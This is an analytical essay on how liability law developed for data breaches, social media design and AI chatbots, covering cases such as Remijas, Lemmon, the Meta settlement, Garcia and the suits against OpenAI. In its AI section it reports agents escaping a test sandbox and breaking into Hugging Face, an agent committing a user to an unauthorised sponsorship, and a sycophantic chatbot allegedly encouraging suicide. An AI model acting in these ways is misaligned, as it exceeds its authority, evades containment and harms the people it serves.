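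Two recent cases may test software makers' protection from liability. In 2023 hackers used a flaw in MOVEit, Progress Software's file transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled in December 2024 that most of the people suing Progress and its customers had standing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. A Georgia judge ruled in May 2025 that Delta Air Lines could pursue a claim against CrowdStrike for gross negligence, a more serious kind of carelessness that contractual limits on damages often do not cover.

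### Whether the law is settled

Federal appeals courts still disagree about what *TransUnion* means for data breaches. In 2022 hackers took the driver's licence numbers of nearly 3 million people from Elephant Insurance, apparently through a quotation website that filled in the numbers automatically. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (Richardson, 2025), a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel held that two of the four named plaintiffs could seek damages. Those two had found their numbers on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade data, and the court held that this resembled the traditional wrong of publicising someone's private affairs. The other two could not sue, because only a few hackers may have seen their numbers.

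Loewenson (2025) explains in *The Question of Standing in Leaks of Non-'Salacious' Data* that two other appeals courts had rejected similar claims. One of them, the Chicago court that had decided *Remijas*, reasoned in 2023 that a licence number is neutral rather than embarrassing. Elephant's case gave the Supreme Court a chance to resolve the disagreement, but the parties settled and the Court dismissed the petition in May 2026, according to *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (Mealey's, 2026).

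Proving where a thief got the data has become another obstacle. In 2023 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, accepted that people face a real risk when thieves deliberately take their data (Claims Journal (2023)). In June 2026 the same court rejected a suit over a 2019 attack on a Puerto Rico hospital that held data on 522,493 patients. The plaintiff had found a fraudulent phone account in her name more than four years after the attack. According to Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026), she had not shown when the thief opened the account, that she had guarded her data carefully elsewhere, or that the stolen records contained what the thief needed. The court in *Remijas* had warned that a victim who sues early may have no injury yet, but that waiting gives the company more room to blame another source.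 Asbestos workers had faced a similar choice between suing before they were ill and running out of time.

Trial judges reach different results even within one state. In January 2026, a federal judge in Georgia let employees pursue a negligence claim over a breach (Mealey's, *Only Employees' Negligence Claim Over Cyberattack Remains After Dismissal*, 2026). Three months later, another Georgia suit failed for lack of standing because the court considered the risk of identity theft speculative (Orrick, *Court rules 'speculative' identity theft risk insufficient for standing*, 2026). A Michigan federal court found standing but still dismissed the negligence claim because the plaintiffs had inferred causation from the timing of the fraud (Inside Class Actions, *Standing Found but Negligence Fails*, 2026).

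| Event | Year | Years from 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ruling (*Remijas*) | 2015 | 12 |
| Notification laws in all fifty states | 2018 | 15 |
| First state supreme court to recognise a duty to protect data (*Dittman*) | 2018 | 15 |
| Material payout to consumers (Equifax) | 2019 | 16 |
| Statutory damages in California | 2020 | 17 |
| Settled law | Not by 2026 | More than 23 |

Lawyers can now predict that a large breach will bring class actions within weeks, and that a suit that survives will probably settle for a few dollars per person. Whether a suit will survive is much harder to predict, because that depends on the court, the kind of data and what the thieves have done with it. The law is therefore still unsettled, so data breaches are a censored case with a lag of at least 23 years.

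## Social media liability, from immunity to the Meta settlement

People who blamed a social media company for an injury had to overcome Section 230, an obstacle that data breach victims did not face. Since 1996, this law has protected online services from liability for what their users post. Lawyers took about 25 years to find a reliable way around it, which was to sue over an app's design instead of its users' posts.

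Social media's deployment is better dated from 2010 than from 2004, when Facebook opened only to Harvard students. In Pew Research Center surveys, about 5% of American adults used social media in 2005 and about half did by 2011. The recent lawsuits mostly concern phone apps like Instagram, which appeared in 2010. Starting from 2004 instead adds six years to every lag.

### Section 230 and *Zeran*

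Early online services were safer from lawsuits if they never looked at what people posted. In 1991 a federal judge in New York found that CompuServe, which did not screen posts, was not liable for a defamatory one. The judge compared the company to a bookshop that has not read the books it sells. In 1995 a New York state judge treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher because it removed some offensive messages, which made it potentially liable for those it missed. According to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Congress wanted Section 230 to remove this perverse incentive. The statute forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A service can still be liable for content it creates itself, so lawyers dispute whether the statute protects chatbots.

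The first appeals court to interpret the statute read it very broadly. In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack, telling buyers to call Kenneth Zeran in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but he was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL became liable once he had warned it, just as a bookseller is liable for continuing to sell a book after learning that it is defamatory. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), the federal appeals court in Richmond rejected this argument. It reasoned that if each complaint created a risk of liability, AOL would delete whatever anyone complained about.

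Other courts adopted this reading and applied it well beyond defamation. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a girl had joined MySpace at 13 by claiming to be 18, and a man she met through it had sexually assaulted her. Her family argued that the site should have had better safety measures, such as age checks. The federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that this was another attempt to hold a publisher liable for its users' messages. In a later case, a man sued the dating app Grindr after his former boyfriend used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his door. He argued that the app was a defective product, but the appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of his suit as late as 2019.

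### From content to design

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the threshold ruling for social media. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which printed a user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed that Snapchat would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design, and a trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived it. The court reasoned that manufacturers must take reasonable care to design safe products, and that Snap could have done so by changing its filter, without screening users' messages. Snap removed the filter within weeks, so 2021 is a plausible date for the first constraint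 as well, although bad publicity may also have influenced the company.

This reasoning was harder to apply to claims of addiction. Snap had made the speed filter, and the filter could encourage speeding even if nobody else ever saw the picture. An endless feed, by contrast, would hold nobody's attention if the posts were blank. Plaintiffs reply that the way an app delivers posts can make a child unable to stop, whatever the posts contain, much as a slot machine's design keeps people playing whatever pictures are on its reels. *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), from the technology blog Techdirt, rejects this reply, arguing that lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects and so gutted Section 230 without repealing it.

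Federal appeals courts have differed on how far Section 230 protects platforms. In 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a choking "challenge", which the girl died attempting. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. But in 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which had decided *Lemmon*, rejected design claims against Grindr by a man who said that adults he met on the app when he was 15 had raped him. The Supreme Court decided a case on recommendation algorithms in 2023 without interpreting Section 230.

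### The coordinated suits

In September 2021 newspapers began to publish internal Facebook research, copied by former employee Frances Haugen, on how Instagram affected teenagers. Lawsuits by families and school districts multiplied over the following year. In October 2022 a panel of judges sent the federal suits to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, while Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles took charge of the suits in California's state courts. ComplexDiscovery reports that 33 states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in one federal case in 2023. By August 2026 Meta and other companies faced more than 3,000 federal suits, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

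Both judges ruled on Section 230 in late 2023, and they disagreed about whether it barred claims over the design of endless feeds. Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims because she did not think an app fitted the legal definition of a product. But she allowed negligence claims, reasoning that features such as endless scrolling could harm a child whatever the posts contained. Gonzalez Rogers ruled feature by feature. She let plaintiffs sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but held that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms, and the lack of default time limits or night-time blocks.

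### The Los Angeles verdict

The first addiction suit to reach a jury was in Kuhl's court. A 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as K.G.M., testified that she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, had become addicted, and that her mental health had worsened as a result. She sued Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

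The plaintiff's lawyers claimed that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the danger. They pointed to endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications. They had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, even if the harm had other causes (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). Because of Section 230, jurors had to ignore the content she had watched. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that she had spent about a minute a day on its endless feed of short videos.

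On 25 March 2026, after more than forty hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree on each claim, and the votes were 10 to 2. The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta would pay $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000.

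Meta's share of the whole award was $4.2 million, which is about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. The verdict mattered mainly as a bellwether. At $6 million each, the 3,000 federal suits would total $18 billion, though one verdict is a poor guide to the rest because the other plaintiffs have different histories and some are school districts.

The day before, another jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a suit by the state of New Mexico for misleading consumers about how well it protected children from sexual predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). New Mexico's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, so the sum implies at least 75,000 violations. A state suing under such a law can seek a large sum without proving that the company caused any particular child's illness.

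MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict on 9 June. Meta and YouTube filed their appeals in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals can test whether a jury may hold a company liable for an endless feed without in effect holding it liable for the posts. Civil appeals in California commonly take more than a year.

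### The attempt at an early appeal

In the federal cases, Meta and TikTok asked the Ninth Circuit to rule on Section 230 before any trial. A party can normally appeal only after a final judgment. An exception covers a few rulings that an appeals court could not usefully correct later, such as a ruling that denies an official immunity from being tried at all. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it the same kind of immunity.

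On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not protect a company from being sued. If a trial judge wrongly rejects the defence, an appeals court can still overturn the eventual judgment. The court added that Gonzalez Rogers had not finally decided the matter. She had expressed "skepticism" about claims that companies failed to warn users, and had let those claims proceed only "for now".

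The court did not decide the main legal question, which is whether Section 230 bars any of these suits. Many news reports presented the decision as a defeat for Section 230 because thousands of suits could continue, but the companies can ask the court again after a final judgment. The decision also makes settlement more attractive, because even a company with a strong Section 230 defence must first pay for a trial and risk losing it. If the company settles, no appeals court will rule on its defence.

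### The settlement with the states

The first trial of the states' claims opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. In July Meta had told the court that the states' demands came to more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). Meta calculated that figure itself and had reason to make the demands look absurd. The company settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing.

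Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, counts 51, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The higher figure may include Texas, which settled separately for $1 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join. Florida is still suing and called the settlement "peanuts".

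Meta guaranteed the states $12 billion. According to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), it will pay about $5 billion more only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. In that case Meta must also lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily time limit for teenagers. The initial limit is two hours a day, according to PPC Land, and Fortune (2026) reports that the rivals would have to adopt a one-hour limit. Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors.

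Other changes apply whatever Meta's rivals do. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, let them switch to a chronological feed, and remove some filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy. An independent auditor will have access to its staff, systems and raw data. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

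The table compares what Meta has agreed or been ordered to pay with its revenue in 2025.

| Payment | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. verdict (Meta's share) | $4.2 million | 0.002% |
| New Mexico consumer protection verdict | $375 million | 0.2% |
| Texas settlement | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| Settlement with the other states, guaranteed | $12 billion | 6% |
| The same settlement if rivals join | About $17 billion | 8.5% |
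| New Mexico privacy judgment | $25 billion | 12% |

The guaranteed $12 billion of the states' settlement is clearly a material payout. (The $25 billion judgment that Keller mentions is larger, but it concerns data privacy, not app design.) Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), so it is less of a burden than the total suggests. Equal instalments would be $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. If Meta can earn 8% a year on money it has not yet paid, those instalments are equivalent to paying about $8 billion today. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) bases the comparison in its title on the larger, $17 billion total.

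The payments give Meta little reason to be more careful, since it owes the $12 billion no matter how safe its apps become. Any lasting incentive has to come from the changes the settlement requires, the auditor and the remaining lawsuits. The settlement does not cover claims by individuals, school districts or local governments.

### TikTok, YouTube and Snap

TikTok settled with Alabama in late September, shortly before a trial. It agreed to pay $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle with TikTok. Alabama could therefore more than double its money by persuading other states to accept similar terms. Some of the wording matches Meta's agreement, but Keller considers TikTok's promises to change its app much weaker, which suggests that Meta's terms may not become the industry standard.

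The private suits have also continued. Jury selection in a second Los Angeles bellwether trial, against Meta and Snap, began in late October. Meta settled with the plaintiff before it finished, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. YouTube's appeal of the first Los Angeles verdict is therefore especially important, because the parties have not settled that case.

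### Whether it is a turning point

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". The timing supports him, since Meta settled sixteen days after losing its attempt at an early appeal and while a jury was hearing evidence. But pending legislation in California, which Steyer also mentioned, may have influenced Meta too. The person who writes the newsletter Platformer had expected the states to lose but now thinks judges and juries have begun to accept that Section 230 does not protect harmful design.

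Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) drew a comparison with tobacco after the Los Angeles verdict, and others have since compared the settlement with the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. The comparison holds for how state attorneys general obtained large payments over many years after individual smokers had mostly failed in court. It is weaker on causation, because researchers had established that smoking causes lung cancer decades before the tobacco companies paid. A committee of the National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population, although it accepted that particular features could harm some young people. K.G.M. may well have been one of them, but companies can agree to large settlements before good studies exist, as makers of silicone breast implants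 did when they agreed to pay billions.

Some critics think the settlement is too weak. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that it doesn't change endless scrolling, one of the main features in the Los Angeles case. Meetali Jain, who directs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, objected that it relies on parents to police their children's use instead of changing the algorithms that keep children watching. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the states to keep the audit reports confidential, so outside researchers may never learn whether the changes worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute would judge the settlement by whether it measurably reduces harm, and thinks legislation could have a more lasting effect.

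Critics also object that the states have gone too far. Lawfare describes the settlement as "jawboning", in which officials press a company to restrict speech that the First Amendment would not let them restrict directly. Keller thinks that attorneys general are using private deals to get around constitutional limits, without giving the public or young users a chance to object. The court approved the settlement on the day the parties filed it, although its schedule had allowed two weeks for responses.

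Gonzalez Rogers's earlier rulings give this objection some force. In 2023 she held that Section 230 barred design claims over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, and Meta has now promised both. The states therefore obtained by agreement some of what private plaintiffs could not demand in her court. Some of the states' other claims were stronger. According to Platformer, the evidence was overwhelming on at least one, which was brought under a federal law on children's online privacy. A company can break that law by collecting a young child's data without a parent's consent, so the claim did not depend on treating an app's design as defective. Part of the $12 billion may therefore be for breaking an existing privacy law, which makes the settlement weaker evidence that courts have accepted the design theory.

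### Money paid and law settled

| Event | Year | Years from 2004 | Years from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold ruling (*Lemmon*); Snap removes its speed filter | 2021 | 17 | 11 |
| Trial judges let addiction suits proceed | 2023 | 19 | 13 |
| First verdict for a user in an addiction suit (K.G.M.) | 2026 | 22 | 16 |
| Material payout (Meta's settlement with the states) | 2026 | 22 | 16 |
| Settled law | Not by 2026 | More than 22 | More than 16 |

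Section 230 probably explains much of the delay before the threshold ruling. The family in *Doe v. MySpace* had made a design argument thirteen years before *Lemmon*. Without the statute, the appeals court would have had to decide whether MySpace owed the girl a duty of care. The family might still have lost, because the trial judge had also found no such duty.

The material payout came five months after the first addiction verdict, before any appeals court had reviewed that verdict. Meta's agreement binds only Meta and the states that signed it, and sets no precedent. Large platforms now risk having to pay billions to state governments, but whether an injured teenager has a valid claim over an endless feed still depends on which court hears the case.

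## Lawsuits against AI developers since 2022

Less than two years after ChatGPT's release, lawyers were suing chatbot makers on the same theories of defective design they had used against social media companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm founded in 2021 to sue over teenagers' use of social media, helped file the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot in October 2024.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a more precise deployment date than any available for the earlier technologies. By June 2026, almost half of American adults reported using AI chatbots, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The 2022 date suits chatbots better than agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents came into wide use only around 2025, so lags for the injuries they cause should be measured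 from a later date.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the chatbot. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

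The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. They also argued that the app was a service, not a product, according to the case summary site Quimbee. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product under Florida law (Mealey's, 2025), but only for claims about its design, not about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could therefore argue that the app was defective because it did not check users' ages.

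Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. She let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive that output, so the company could have raised the defence again later, but it never did. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that all the defendants had agreed to settle. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that ABC 17 News could not obtain. Without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether the settlements were material for Character Technologies.

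Conway's ruling is weak support for a threshold date. It binds no other court, and she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The free speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the defendants had no automatic right to appeal immediately, and the settlement then ruled out an appeal after trial. The threshold rulings for cars, asbestos, data breaches and social media all came from appeals courts.

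Even so, the ruling showed other families that a judge might accept their theory, and the defendants settled less than eight months later. *Garcia* is best counted as a provisional threshold ruling, three years after ChatGPT's release. If other courts follow it, 2025 will be the right date for the threshold, just as 1916 is the right date for *MacPherson* even though other states were slow to adopt its rule. If appeals courts reject Conway's reasoning, AI has not yet had its threshold ruling.

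Mark Walters, a radio host, sued over a chatbot's output before Garcia did. He filed a defamation suit against OpenAI in June 2023 after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, partly because the journalist who received the false answer had not believed it.

### Injury suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT cut their son off from people who loved him and became his "suicide coach". OpenAI replied in November that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times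 to seek help.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (too ready to flatter users and agree with them). Some plaintiffs are bereaved families, and others are users who say that ChatGPT fed their delusions.

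In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself. Fortune (2025) called it the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide, and the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft. A federal suit over the same deaths is also under way. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it in favour of the state litigation, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

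On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined twelve of the California cases in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the state's version of multidistrict litigation, except that the judge in charge can also oversee the trials. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and that Adam Raine's father opposed it. The order froze all twelve cases, including the oldest, until a coordination judge took over. The delay may be worthwhile if one set of rulings replaces twelve, but in the short run coordination favoured the defendant.

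The plaintiffs who asked for coordination share two main theories. They argue that ChatGPT's design was defective, citing its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. They also argue that OpenAI failed to warn users that these features could make them psychologically dependent.

More than twenty suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026 (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Tech Justice Law (2026) and its partner firms filed four more in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers. Newer suits also cover other kinds of harm. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

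As of early December 2026, no injury suit against the developer of a general-purpose AI model appears to have reached a verdict, and no court appears to have set a trial date in the coordinated cases. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Suits by the states

Ten states sued OpenAI in less than six months.

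| State | Date filed | Main claims |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October 2026 | False claims of safety; use of children's data without proper consent |
| California | 16 November 2026 | Public nuisance, unfair competition |

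Florida has sued OpenAI and also named Sam Altman as a defendant. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At the maximum, 100,000 violations would cost OpenAI $1 billion.

The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed separately in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that August's settlement with Meta encouraged the states. Many of the claims closely copy those against Meta. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

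California's suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits they produced (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He is also seeking civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). OpenAI objects that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

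A public nuisance is an interference with a right that everyone shares, such as a factory polluting a river. The theory is useful to California because the state does not have to find an injured resident and prove what caused the injury. But courts disagree about how broadly it applies. Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in 2021 in a suit over opioid painkillers, while a California appeals court had accepted it in a suit against makers of lead paint. Such suits can also take many years. The lead paint suit began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when three companies agreed to pay $305 million.

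These suits could produce a very large payment before any injured user wins a trial. But most would not establish whether users can sue, because a state can prove deceptive advertising without proving that a chatbot injured anyone. Florida's negligence and strict liability claims raise questions closer to those in the families' cases.

### What courts have yet to decide

Whether a chatbot is a product matters because strict liability generally covers products and not services. A patient cut by a defective scalpel can sue its maker without proving carelessness, which a patient harmed by following a doctor's bad advice would have to prove. Conway called Character.AI a product, but Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles had ruled in 2023 that social media apps were not products. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are also in California state court. If the plaintiffs lose on this point, they can still argue negligence,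 the theory on which K.G.M. won against Meta and YouTube.

Causation is probably the harder problem in suicide cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act for which other people are not liable, except those, such as jailers, who have the person in their care. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

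In four of the coordinated cases, plaintiffs argue that breaking California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide is negligence in itself, according to Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs also have unusually good evidence because chat records preserve every exchange, whereas insulation workers could seldom prove whose asbestos they had breathed. The records cannot show what a teenager would have done without the chatbot, but plaintiffs in California usually have to meet only the substantial-factor test that applied in K.G.M.'s case.

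Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for chatbots than it was for social media, because it covers only information that someone else provided and a chatbot composes its own answers. A developer could reply that its model only recombines what other people wrote. No appeals court appears to have decided how the statute applies to a chatbot, and Conway did not have to interpret it in *Garcia* because the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment. Stan therefore goes too far in writing that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

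The speech defence could be more powerful because it might succeed whether a chatbot is a product or a service. FIRE argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises Conway's refusal to extend that protection to chatbots. Conway objected that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Higher courts may well disagree with her, but even a broad ruling for the developers could still allow claims that do not depend on what a chatbot wrote, such as those about missing age checks.

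The parties also dispute foreseeability, which matters because a careless company is generally liable only for kinds of harm it could reasonably have expected. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense would be much less convincing in the suits over a Canadian shooting. The plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson (2026), says OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to alert the police about the shooter's account, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert them.

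Foreseeability is even harder to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, without his authorisation, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Its developer could hardly have predicted this. If liability required someone to have foreseen the agent's exact steps, nobody would be liable.

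Some scholars answer that developers can foresee failures of this general kind, even if they cannot foresee each one. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but thinks a court would still need a way to divide fault between the user and the developer. Yao proposes searching the agent's log for the point where it departed from the task the user had authorised. A California statute already prevents developers and users from escaping liability merely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

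Blame for the Hugging Face break-in is easier to assign, because OpenAI was running the test itself and had no customer to share responsibility. The break-in also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a later one of the same kind was unforeseeable.

### How jurors might divide the blame

Jurors may blame the AI system itself, which nobody can sue. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four short cases, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. They divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault.

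In the first round, 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, part of it went to the victim or the user rather than the company in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it.

This shift in blame can decide whether a victim gets anything. Suppose a juror thinks the victim of a $100,000 injury was 40% at fault, the company 35% and the AI 25%. If the AI's share moves to the company, the victim can collect $60,000. If it moves to the victim, the victim is 65% at fault and gets nothing in the many states that bar claims by people who were mostly at fault. In the ChatGPT suicide cases, the person who died was also the user, so blame that moves to the user or the victim could reduce the family's award.

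In a third round, some participants learned about these all-or-nothing legal rules, and an on-screen calculator showed how their percentages would change the payment. These participants rarely moved anyone's share across a cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest making a careless company that deploys or uses generative AI liable for the victim's full compensation, even when someone else shares the fault. They think jurors would be unlikely to undermine such a rule. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants read short summaries by themselves, while real jurors hear days of testimony and have to persuade one another.

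### Faster routes to payment

Copyright owners obtained a large sum from an AI developer before any injured user is known to have done so. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but Anthropic still faced a trial for downloading millions of pirated copies. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion in September 2025, thirteen months after the first complaint. Alsup gave preliminary approval that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). Final approval came in July 2026. The payout was material, since Anthropic would have needed annual revenue above $150 billion for it to fall below the 1% line.

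Copyright law made Anthropic's settlement possible because it sets damages by statute, at $750 to $150,000 per work if the copying was wilful. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, so Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion without the authors having to prove any lost sales. It paid about $3,000 per work. A bereaved family suing an AI developer has no such range of damages set by statute and must prove both causation and loss.

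Tesla lost a jury trial in August 2025 over its Autopilot driver assistance system. In 2019, a driver in Florida using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and his car ran through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jurors added $200 million in punitive damages. The total was about 0.25% of Tesla's annual revenue, so it was not financially material.

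*Benavides* shows that a jury can hold a company liable for an automated system even when a human was also careless. It is a limited guide to chatbot cases, because a car is clearly a product and a collision can clearly kill. Even with those advantages for the plaintiffs, the verdict came six years after the crash and ten years after Tesla released Autopilot.

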